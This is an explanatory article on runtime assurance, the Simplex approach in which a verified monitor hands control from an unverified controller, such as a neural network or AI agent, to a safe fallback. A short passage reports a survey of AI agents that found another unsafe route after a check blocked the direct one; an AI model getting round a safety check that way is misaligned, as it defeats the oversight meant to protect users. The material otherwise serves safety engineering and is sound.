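# Runtime assurance that substitutes a safe action instead of blocking an unsafe one

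## What a safety check can do when an action fails

Runtime assurance lets a system use a component that nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network, where mistakes are dangerous. A small trusted monitor watches the system while it runs. The component's commands pass through unchanged until one would lead to danger, and then a trusted fallback acts in its place so the system keeps going. Engineers developed the idea in the 1990s for factories and aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists later uses in road vehicles, air traffic control, spacecraft and walking robots. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file.

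A check that only refuses unsafe actions is simpler to build than one that substitutes safe actions. It is enough for much ordinary software, but not for an aircraft.

### Refuse, stop, ask or replace

Suppose a small aircraft is flown by a learned autopilot, whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written control laws. The autopilot commands a dive that would end too close to the ground, and a safety check catches the command before it reaches the control surfaces.

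The check could block the command, which means refusing it without sending another. Until a new command arrives, the control surfaces hold their last position or drift back to neutral, and the aircraft keeps moving, perhaps deeper into the dive, under a setting that nobody chose or checked. Halting the whole system is worse, because switching off the flight computer doesn't slow the aircraft or steer it away from the ground.

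There may not be time to ask a person. Hobbs and colleagues recount an F-16 flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a hard turn. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, pulled the jet out of the dive.

The remaining option is substitution, which means carrying out a safe action in place of the one proposed. Here, the safe action is to level the wings and pull up. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers designs of this kind. In the paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe an example from a software specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration. A recovery function takes over when a machine-learning autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot is a second backup who can disengage the autopilot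 or take the yoke. Substitution and human control can therefore be used as successive layers, neither of which leaves the aircraft without a command.

A safety check can block an AI agent working at a computer much more easily than an aircraft in flight, which cannot simply do nothing. If the agent proposes to delete a folder and the check refuses, the folder is still there an hour later. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that use software tools, defines a check as able to allow an irreversible action, block it or substitute another before it goes through. Blocking commits an empty action.

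Vehicles that can stop fall between the two. A car can stop in a safe place, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, and so can an aircraft that lands vertically, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to find a safe circular path and keep flying it. The first designers made a similar distinction. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) made the trusted safety unit optional and intended it for physical equipment that can do damage when it fails.

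Doing nothing is usually safe for software, but not always. If a check stops an agent after it has debited one account but before it has credited the other, the transfer is left half finished. Refusing an action also may not end the danger. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that found another unsafe route after a check blocked the direct one. Pausing to ask a person works only if the action waits for the answer. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) documents a flaw in agent frameworks that let an email or payment go out while the run was waiting for approval, because the action was in the same step as the approval request.

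Agent tools already have separate settings for blocking an action and halting the run. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules, has four severity levels. One halts the run immediately. Another blocks the call, gives the agent the reason and lets it try again, but halts the run after too many blocked calls. None of the four replaces the bad action with a different one.

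### The parts and their names

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted component | The capable but unverified part whose actions the system checks | A hospital patient with a button that releases morphine |
| Monitor | The trusted part that watches the system and decides whose action takes effect | A driving instructor beside a learner |
| Fallback | The trusted source of actions for when a check fails | The oxygen mask above an airline seat |
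| Gate | A check that every proposed action must pass before it takes effect | The bank's approval before a card payment goes through |
| Safe state | A condition of the whole system that lies within its stated safety limits | A lift moving with its doors shut |
| False trip | An intervention against an action that would have been safe | A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast |

Sha uses the morphine button in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* to show that the untrusted component can be a person. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Safety depends on the whole system, not just the action. For example, a dive that is harmless at 20,000 feet is fatal at 500.

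The names for the two components vary between fields. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) follows the older control literature in calling the untrusted component the advanced controller and the fallback the baseline controller, while F3269 calls them the Complex Function and the Recovery Function.

Sha shows how the parts work together in a program that sorts lists. The untrusted component is a fast sorting routine that nobody has managed to verify. The fallback is Bubble Sort, which is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The fast routine can access the list only through a small verified object that lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. When the routine finishes, a verified check goes through the output once to confirm that it is in order, and a timer guards against a routine that never finishes. If the result is late or wrong, Bubble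 Sort sorts the list, whereas a check that only blocked errors would return no list. The user therefore always gets a correctly sorted list, and usually gets it quickly.

### An idea from the factory floor

The original problem was fear of upgrades. Sha and colleagues describe a plant whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality and had demonstrated it on a pilot line. It required only a small change to the control program, but the line manager did not want it because the technician who wrote the program had left, and the last attempt to modify it had shut down the whole process and cost thousands of dollars.

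The standard protection of the time, several computers voting on each output, did not help. If engineers upgrade one computer in three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the faulty output wins the vote. Sha and colleagues called this the upgrade paradox.

The Simplex architecture keeps a simple, proven controller on hand while a new one runs the equipment, and switches to the proven one if the new one pushes the equipment out of bounds. In a demonstration, it balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked, but their changes could only improve the balancing, not worsen it.

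Nagarajan and colleagues credit the term "Simplex" to Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, although the 1995 report already uses it. The 1998 paper demonstrated the method on a vapour-deposition process used in chip manufacturing. Sha's 2001 article introduced the slogan "using simplicity to control complexity" for the principle. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation under Sha, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

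Sha's favourite working example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, Clark and others at the US Air Force Research Laboratory later applied the name "run time assurance" to this family of designs, in 2013.

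### Why verify the wrapper and not the network

Runtime assurance is worthwhile only if the monitor and fallback are easier to verify than the component they guard. A neural network is much harder to verify than they are. Commercial aviation requires evidence about any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so testing alone cannot provide the evidence. Hobbs and colleagues note that deep networks are also often too complex for rigorous guarantees by proof.

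As Sha observes, engineers often cannot determine whether a command from a complex controller is correct, but they can often determine whether the fallback can still handle the state that the command leads to. The monitor therefore checks that state instead of the command's correctness. If the fallback can handle the state, the monitor allows the command; if not, the fallback takes over. The proof then has to cover the physics of the machine and the behaviour of the fallback, but not the network.

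The fallback can be crude. For a ground rover, Phan and colleagues consider one that brakes as hard as it can, with a stopping distance given by a textbook formula. Nobody has to prove that this fallback would get the rover to its destination. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't need to repeat it when they change that controller. The second benefit may well matter more when the main controller is a network that its developers keep retraining.

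There is also a rough quantitative argument about where to spend effort. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides on Sha's 2001 article, gives the model. Over a fixed period, and with the constants set to one, a program of complexity C that received development effort E works correctly with probability

R = e^(−C/E).

If one team spends a whole budget of 10 on a program of complexity 1, the program reaches a reliability of e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. If three teams split that budget, each version reaches only e^(−0.3), about 0.74. Even if the versions' faults are independent, a majority vote among them is right with probability 0.83, which is worse than the single program. A core program a tenth as complex, with just a third of the budget, reaches e^(−0.03), about 0.97. The figures are illustrative, and the formula is a convenient assumption that fits the premises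 "complexity breeds bugs" and "all budgets are finite". But the example shows why Simplex concentrates effort on one small reliable core instead of several copies of everything.

Someone still has to verify that core, and some of the checks are easy to overlook. Sha requires that faults in the untrusted component cannot corrupt the trusted parts, that the trusted code runs on time, and that the fallback works under every fault the designers have assumed possible. The extra parts also cost money, can fail, and give an attacker more to target. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would meet the requirements, and they say that designers who use it still need some confidence in the main controller.

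The argument fails if the monitor is as opaque as the system it monitors. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) illustrates this with a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Only 40 of its 100 first plans were valid. A conventional program that checks each plan against the rules of the puzzle lets through only valid ones, however bad the planner is. When GPT-4 did the judging instead, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones. A newer model would presumably judge better, but an unverified judge would still leave open whether the system can be trusted, which the wrapper was meant to settle.

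### The pressure to loosen the check

A safety check, even a perfectly verified one, gives no protection once someone switches it off. Availability pressure is the push to loosen, bypass or switch off a check because it interrupts useful work. Every intervention interrupts something, and a false trip does so for no benefit. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who expected that a single false "fly-up", an automatic climb away from ground that posed no threat, would lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. They say people tolerate false alarms from lift doors more easily because they can nearly always take the stairs. If that comparison is right, the pressure depends on how disruptive each interruption is as well as how many there are.

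Substitution might help here because people may have less reason to weaken a check that keeps work moving. Suppose two checks have the same number of false alarms. If the first check blocks the action, each false alarm leaves a task unfinished and somebody has to sort it out. If the second substitutes a safe action, the task continues after a detour. If people weaken checks in proportion to the trouble that interruptions cause them, the second check should stay on longer.

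The pilot's remark is a problem for this claim, because a fly-up is itself a substitution. The aircraft keeps flying, yet the pilot still expected colleagues to reach for the switch. People may resent having a right action replaced with a wrong one more than having it blocked. Evidence from aircraft alone cannot settle the comparison, because a check that only blocks is hardly an option in flight. That would require evidence from settings where designers could have built either kind of check and someone recorded what users did with it.

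## Deciding when to take over and when to hand control back

A switching rule must keep the system from ever entering an unsafe state and, subject to that, let the complex, untrusted controller run as much as possible (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015, *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*). Always choosing the fallback would be safe but would make the untrusted controller pointless, while a monitor that waited too long would switch when the fallback could no longer keep the system safe. Where the designer sets the switching point between these extremes also determines how many false trips users will see.

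### Why a safe next state is not enough

A monitor that looks only one step ahead and allows any action that leads to a safe state can take over too late. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a three-state system. The fallback could keep the system in its starting state forever. The untrusted component proposes a move to a second state, which is itself safe, so the monitor allows it. But from there every action by either controller leads to the third state, which is unsafe, so the monitor's next check comes too late. Looking further ahead doesn't help in general, because for any fixed look-ahead, there can be a longer chain of safe states from which the system can't avoid an unsafe one.

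Momentum causes the same problem in real machines. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and is 11 m from a wall. A monitor that looks half a second ahead doesn't intervene, because the car will still be 1 m short of the wall by then. But even if the fallback braked immediately, at 5 m/s², the car would hit the wall at about 17 m/s.

The rule that works depends on the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can provably keep the system safe from then on. Miller and colleagues define it as a set that contains no unsafe state and in which one step of the fallback from any state ends in the set again. The monitor lets the untrusted component act only if every state the system could reach before the next check is in the set.

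The proof starts with the system in the recoverable set. If the untrusted component acts, the next state is in the set because the monitor checked it. If the fallback acts, the next state is in the set by definition. So the system never leaves the set, which contains no unsafe states. The proof assumes nothing about how the untrusted component works.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on learned control of mobile phone networks, calls it a common error to confuse the recoverable set with the safe set. A monitor that waits until the system reaches the edge of the safe set acts too late, unless the fallback is strong enough to hold the system at that edge. The paper therefore places the recoverable set inside the safe set, and within the recoverable set it defines a smaller set where the monitor does not intervene. The edge of this smallest set is the trigger threshold,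 where the monitor hands control to the fallback. The paper also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the component it replaces, since otherwise it could not undo what that component had done.

The trigger threshold is set inside the recoverable set because the state can change between checks. A common method, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the recoverable set by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a time step. The switch should also happen before the system first leaves the region where recovery is proven. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) describes a method for robots working near their physical limits that searches for the best moment to switch, but excludes any moment after that first exit. Even if the robot later drifted back in, waiting until then to switch would leave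 it unprotected while it was outside.

### How engineers compute the recoverable set

One classical method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that falls while the fallback is in control. A system that starts at or below a level c therefore stays there, so all states in that range are recoverable if none of them is unsafe. For a linear model, the usual choice is V(x) = xᵀPx, where x lists the state variables and P is a matrix of weights. The states with V(x) ≤ c form an ellipsoid. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) gives each of several fallbacks its own ellipsoid and checks every proposed action against all of them.

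Checking whether a state lies inside an ellipsoid takes a computer almost no time. But limits on speed and position tend to form a box, and an ellipsoid inside a box misses the corners, even where the fallback could have kept the system safe. The largest ellipse inside a rectangle covers 79% of its area, while the largest ellipsoid inside a six-dimensional box covers only 8% of its volume. For a strongly nonlinear machine, there is also no general method for finding a suitable function.

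Reachability analysis instead starts from a region of states and computes every state the fallback could lead to, step by step, until no new ones appear. If none of them is unsafe, together they form a recoverable set. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) explains that no algorithm can always decide which states are reachable in systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, so the tools enclose the reachable states in simple shapes such as boxes. Each enclosure also takes in some states the system can't reach, and this error accumulates. The computation may never settle, or it may include an unsafe state that the real system would never enter. In both cases, the set that engineers can prove recoverable is smaller than the set from which the fallback would actually keep the system safe.

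Nonlinear motion and changes of mode, rather than size alone, make the set hard to compute. *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2019) analysed a system with a billion state variables, although its equations were essentially linear and had a helpful structure. Black-Box Simplex avoids computing the set in advance by keeping a checked sequence of safe moves ready.

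Another option is to compute reachable states while the system runs, though little time is available. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale racing car in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*. In each 50-millisecond control period, the program had 25 milliseconds to compute a region containing everywhere the car could go in the next second if it held its current command. If time remained, it repeated the calculation with finer steps. The monitor compared this region with the walls and traffic cones, not with a recoverable set, and the fallback was unverified. The car crashed in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs. Of these crashes, 53 happened at the highest speed with networks trained to imitate another driver, and a longer look-ahead eliminated those 53 in later runs. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car can enter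 states from which every path ends in a collision.

### A braking example

Suppose that a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback simply brakes. The monitor checks every T seconds. The car's speed is v, the learned controller can accelerate by at most a, and the brakes can slow the car by at least b. The fallback must take over if the distance to the obstacle is less than

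d = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the car covers before the next check if the learned controller accelerates as hard as it can. The last term is the distance the car then needs to brake to a stop from its higher speed. At 20 m/s, with a check every half second, maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s², the sum is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1, or about 54 m.

A proof has to hold on wet roads and with worn tyres too. If the engineers can guarantee braking of only 3 m/s², the last term grows to 73.5 m and the fallback takes over at about 84 m. On a dry road the brakes deliver 5 m/s², so every takeover between 84 and 54 m is a false trip. These would not be rare, because a controller that slows the car at a gentle 3 m/s² could start braking at 80 m and stop in time, but the fallback would already have taken over.

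This monitor's false trips come from the margin that makes the proof hold in the worst case, not from a fault. The same happens wherever engineers replace an unknown quantity with a pessimistic bound. A stronger guarantee therefore tends to cause more interruptions unless the model, the sensors or the fallback also improves. Lowering the threshold may be a mistake even when an operator complains about needless takeovers and is right about nearly all of them.

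The margins matter more when there is little room. In simulations by Musau and colleagues, one network kept control 99% of the time on an empty track at 0.5 m/s, but only 44% at 1.5 m/s. Their laboratory track was mostly less than a metre wide, compared with at least two metres in the simulation. The car never crashed in 80 runs on the laboratory track, but the learned controllers had control only about 9% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the network and settings.

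Even a perfectly computed recoverable set can produce false trips. Miller and colleagues change their three-state example so that the untrusted component always moves straight back after moving to the second state. Letting it act all the time would then be safe. But the monitor never lets it act, because the fallback could not get back from the second state and the safety proof ignores how the untrusted component behaves.

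### Cutting needless takeovers

The simplest remedy is to check more often. In the braking example with good brakes, ten checks a second instead of two would bring the takeover distance down from 54 m to 43 m. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, worked out this kind of link for drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, using software that checks every step of a proof. In one case two drones approach each other head-on, and the fallback moves one of them sideways. It must take over once the gap between them shrinks to

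D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)),

where D is the required separation, V the top speed, A the sideways acceleration and τ the longest time between checks. The square root is the time needed to move sideways by D. With illustrative values of 10 m for D, 20 m/s for V and 5 m/s² for A, the fallback takes over at 110 m if the monitor checks every half second and at 94 m if it checks every tenth of a second.

Slow checking can also break the guarantee altogether. Slagel and colleagues discovered only by attempting a formal proof that, when a drone follows a leader, the monitor must check at least once in the time the follower needs to brake from its highest to its lowest permitted speed. They could not complete the proof without this limit on τ.

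A different approach is to extend the proof to more states while the system runs. When the untrusted component proposes a move out of the recoverable set, the method of Maderbacher and colleagues first tries to prove that the fallback could also handle the new state. If the proof succeeds, the method adds that state and those that follow from it to the set, so the same move causes no takeover next time.

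Their small worked example has one quantity that must stay between −3 and 8. The initial proof covers only the range from −1 to 2. When the untrusted controller's command would move the value to 4, a new proof extends the range to 4. For a move to 6, the proof fails because the fallback itself is flawed. It does nothing above 5, so a rising value keeps rising. The program then searches for a repair and finds that two "down" commands bring the value back into the proven range. It adds them to the fallback, and a second repair extends the range to the upper limit of 8.

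Maderbacher and colleagues also tested the method with a simulated racing car on models of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The first laps needed many new proofs, but the number settled at around 40 per lap. The initial region took about 20 minutes to compute, each later proof took less than a second, and an ordinary switching decision took about 10 milliseconds. A system that cannot wait for a proof can let the fallback act and use the result next time. Repairs were far slower. Ten laps with repairs took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone, so they recommend doing repairs in a simulator before deployment.

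Over 15,000 control cycles, the program needed 803 successful extensions when it tried to prove and add larger blocks of states at once, compared with 2,945 for smaller blocks. But with larger blocks, more attempts failed and the fallback took over 268 times instead of 123.

This remedy seems the most attractive for a system under pressure to stay available. It removes only false trips that engineers have proved unnecessary, whereas lowering the threshold also removes justified interventions. But it depends on an accurate model of the machine. If the model misrepresents the brakes, for example, the larger set will be wrong too.

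Other researchers learn the switching rule from experience. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace. Its fallback cut the motors and opened a parachute. Without intervention, the drone left the box on about a quarter of its flights in the random winds they chose. The conventional rule opened the parachute when the drone came within a fixed distance of the boundary. The learned rule also used the drone's speed and the wind, so it could tell a drone drifting towards the boundary from one flying away from it. Training penalized the rule when the drone left the box and when the parachute opened, and changing the second penalty changed how readily the rule opened the parachute. Across the range of settings, the learned rule gave a better trade-off between keeping the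 drone in the box and avoiding use of the parachute.

Training failed at first because the program tried random actions to learn their effects. It made hundreds or thousands of choices per flight, so it opened the parachute on every flight and had no completed missions to learn from. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting from flights that used the fixed-distance rule. They also limited the learned rule to a weighted sum of a few measurements, since a deep network would have made the switch as hard to verify as the autopilot it guarded.

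Miller and colleagues did use a neural network for the switch. They rewarded it for each step in which the untrusted controller ran, and penalised it more for entering an unsafe state than any accumulated reward could offset. They prove that if a safe switching policy exists, the best policy under these rewards is safe. They compared the trained switches with a rule based on reachability analysis in 100 randomised simulations of each task. The table shows the share of time the untrusted controller was in control.

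| Simulated task | Learned switch | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Vehicle following a leader | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither method allowed a safety violation in these runs. The cruise-control result is the most informative because Miller and colleagues could compute the recoverable set exactly in that case and used it in the reachability rule. Even so, the untrusted controller could apparently have run safely for more than three times as long as that rule allowed.

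Learned switches have drawbacks that the percentages don't measure. The theorem covers only the best possible policy, and training does not always find it, as shown by the two tasks where the learned switch did worse. Evidence that a particular trained switch is safe therefore comes from tests. A switch trained with one controller may also rely on how that controller tends to behave, so engineers would have to retrain and retest the switch after changing the controller, which is work that runtime assurance was supposed to spare them.

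### Handing control back

A parachute ends the flight, so the system can switch to it only once. In other systems, how much a false trip disrupts the mission depends on whether and how soon the untrusted component gets control back. If a rover's fallback brakes and never returns control, the rover is safe but its mission is over, so the substitution was little better for the user than a halt.

In the original Simplex designs, according to Phan and colleagues, a controller that had proposed an unrecoverable action stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. This made sense for software upgrades, because a faulty new program would probably fail the same way again until someone fixed it, and the old controller could run the plant while an engineer looked for the bug. The arrangement suits a neural network less well, because the network may fail in one unusual situation and do well everywhere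 else.

Returning control as soon as the danger has passed can cause chattering, or rapid switching between the two controllers. Suppose the fallback takes over at 54 m from an obstacle and hands back at 55 m. The untrusted controller heads toward the obstacle again, so the fallback soon has to take over again. Maderbacher and colleagues saw this in a simulation of two water tanks, where an untrusted controller kept the inflow high and the fallback kept closing the valve just before the tanks overflowed. ASTM F3269 also addresses chattering.

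Noise in the measurements can have the same effect. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (2026), a paper on industrial process control, warns of chattering and even chaotic behaviour in schemes that switch between simple controllers, although it finds that well-designed controllers usually need no special limit on switching. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable alone. The proof given earlier covers any pattern of switching, so it still holds when the system chatters, but the system can jerk about inside its recoverable set, wearing out its machinery and making no progress.

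Most remedies for rapid switching make the condition for handing control back stricter than the condition for taking over. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, the fallback returns control only when V(x) ≤ αc, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.25, the system must return to an ellipsoid half as wide as the recoverable one. Phan and colleagues use distance for their rover. When the rover is moving at its full speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the nearest obstacle closer than 0.41 m. It hands control back only once that distance reaches 0.81 m, which rules out another takeover for at least four time steps.

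Another approach is to wait before returning control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* sets a dwell time, a minimum period for the fallback to settle the system. Musau and colleagues return control only after the learned controller has proposed safe commands for 25 control periods in a row, or 1.25 seconds. Slagel and colleagues prove a separate property: from a state that triggered the fallback, there is at least one possible course of events in which the fallback brings the system back to a state where the untrusted controller may resume. Without such a proof, a fallback could keep the system safe but never return control.

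*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) applies a weighted mixture of the two controllers' commands and shifts the weights gradually, instead of switching from one controller to the other. This should make the ride smoother, but the basic Simplex proof covers only the fallback's own commands, so the mixture needs a separate safety argument.

### Retraining the network while the fallback is in control

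The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the failed network while the fallback is in control. The network keeps proposing actions, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulation predicts where each action would have led, and training penalises those that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set. The network regains control when the machine is far enough from the threshold that triggers a takeover, or when a simulation of the network predicts no new takeover in the near future. The monitor keeps checking afterwards, so a poorly chosen return condition reduces performance but not safety.

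Phan and colleagues tried this retraining on the simulated rover, which had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs the fallback took over in 456 and was in control for about 71,000 time steps, each of which gave the network one training update. They then tested the network without its fallback from 1,000 random starting points. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for another three million steps helped much less, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations where the network had failed. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the test is little evidence of how the network would perform in new surroundings. Even in these surroundings, 8 failures in 1,000 runs are still far too many to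 remove the monitor.

Phan and colleagues' second test, also a simulation, used a linear model of a patient with type 1 diabetes and an artificial pancreas, a controller that doses insulin. An overdose is dangerous because the controller cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the fallback can only turn the pump off. They deliberately left the network undertrained. It reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

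Phan and colleagues also compared two ways of training a network to control a simulated inverted pendulum under the protection of a fallback. In one, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable action, and the network learned from the replacement as training continued. In the other, the network received a penalty for its own bad action, and the fallback then ended the attempt safely. When tested without a fallback, the networks trained on replacements took an unrecoverable action in every run, after an average of about 15 of a possible 500 steps, while the networks trained with penalties completed all 1,000 runs. This held for both of the standard learning algorithms tested. Substituting actions to keep the machine safe can leave the network itself no safer, unless the training also records what the network tried to do.

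## What the fallback must guarantee, and how fallbacks fail

Even when the monitor switches at the right moment, the system can still crash if the fallback fails. The fallback must be ready when the monitor switches to it, and it must keep the system safe starting from any state in which that switch might happen. The fault that broke the untrusted component must not also break the fallback.

A designer can easily miss one of these requirements. A parachute saves a drone at 100 m but not at 3 m, where it has no time to open. A program that plans an escape route is useless if it finishes too late to prevent the crash. If low sun blinds the camera that a learned driver relies on, a fallback that needs the same camera to find the edge of the road will fail too. The proofs in the previous section concern the system's true state, but a real fallback acts on sensor readings, so a wrong reading can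 make it unsafe even when the proof is correct.

### Stopping or carrying on

Some fallbacks bring the system to rest, while others continue the task at lower performance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) suggest that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and that a group of fast fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that don't cross. Circling keeps the aircraft safe until a person steps in, but doesn't get them to their destinations. By contrast, the Boeing 777's secondary controller lets the crew complete the flight.

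A fallback that stops the machine is usually easier to verify than one that continues the journey, because engineers have to prove only that the machine stops safely and is safe once stopped. A fallback that continues must handle any conditions it meets on the rest of the journey, but the user loses less each time the monitor intervenes.

The proof for a stopping fallback assumes that a stopped system is safe, and the vocabulary of self-driving cars makes this assumption easy to overlook. When a car can't continue, it should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and the industry document that defines the term excludes safety from its scope.

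### Checking a backup plan at every step

In the original Simplex design, engineers have to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. This rules out some of the best control methods, such as neural networks and model-predictive control, which plans the next few moves by re-solving an optimisation problem at every step.

The Black-Box Simplex Architecture of Mehmood and colleagues does without this proof. Its fallback is a stored list of future commands that the monitor has already checked. An unverified planner writes the lists, and it may be wrong, because the monitor judges each list before relying on it. Each control step has four parts:

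1. The untrusted component proposes a command.
2. The planner writes a plan that starts with this command and then tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, the monitor stores it in place of the old one. If not, the monitor keeps the old plan.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the list. If only one command is left, it stays on the list and the system repeats it.

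A plan is permanently safe if the system stays within its limits while it carries out the plan's commands in order and then repeats the last one forever. This must hold for every disturbance the designers have allowed for, such as gusts of wind.

Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s toward a wall 30 m away. It can brake at 6 m/s², and each step lasts one second. The untrusted component proposes accelerating to 12 m/s, and the planner produces the plan "accelerate, brake, brake, stay put". The car would cover 11 m while accelerating and 12 m while braking, so it would stop 7 m short of the wall. The monitor stores the plan and the car accelerates.

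The untrusted component then proposes accelerating again, to 14 m/s. The car would cover 13 of the remaining 19 m in that second and then need more than 16 m to stop, so the monitor rejects the new plan. The car instead follows the next command in the stored plan, which is to brake. A second later it is moving at 6 m/s with 10 m left. If the untrusted component now proposed holding that speed for a second, the car would have 4 m left and need only 3 m to stop, so the monitor would accept the proposal and return control to the untrusted component.

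Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the untrusted component and the planner do, provided it starts with a permanently safe plan and the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof resembles the one for the recoverable set. After each step, the rest of the stored plan is still safe, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe plan.

A monitor that rejected every plan would also satisfy this theorem, so a second theorem covers transparency, the property that a check never alters behaviour that already obeys the rule. The second theorem has three conditions: every command from the untrusted component leaves at least one permanently safe plan open, the planner finds such a plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every such plan. Under these conditions, the system carries out the untrusted component's command at every step.

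Real planners rarely meet the second condition. When a planner misses a safe plan, the result is a false trip, which is much better than an accident.

The monitor has already checked the stored plan, so the plan is available when the system needs it. If the planner gets stuck in an endless loop, or a check takes too long, the system follows that plan. Mehmood and colleagues also suggest running the two unverified programs on separate hardware from the monitor, so that neither can crash the monitor's operating system. But the monitor, the sensors and the model of the machine still have to be right. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider the need for an accurate model a great burden, since conventional control proofs need one too.

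### Robots and aircraft crossing a circle

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulations where robots or aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle and all head for the opposite side, so they would meet in the middle. In one test, 12 robots had to stay at least 1.7 units apart, and the closest any two came was 1.724 units. The monitor rejected the proposed plan 10 times, and every robot still reached its target. In another test, with seven robots, the planner itself produced a plan in which two paths crossed, and the stored plan from the previous step kept the robots apart.

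The aircraft were simulated F-16s flying at 807 feet per second, and the monitor required them to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. The initial stored plan had every aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever. The planner used neural networks that compress the large lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of ACAS Xu has covered encounters between two aircraft. With more than two, each aircraft ran the networks against every other aircraft and followed the advice for the closest one. The table compares how close the aircraft came to each other when the networks' advice was applied directly and when they flew under Black-Box Simplex.

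| Aircraft | Networks alone | Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but Black-Box Simplex was more transparent. It let the aircraft fly closer to the straight lines they had proposed, while the networks alone sent them on wide detours. With 15 aircraft, the aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

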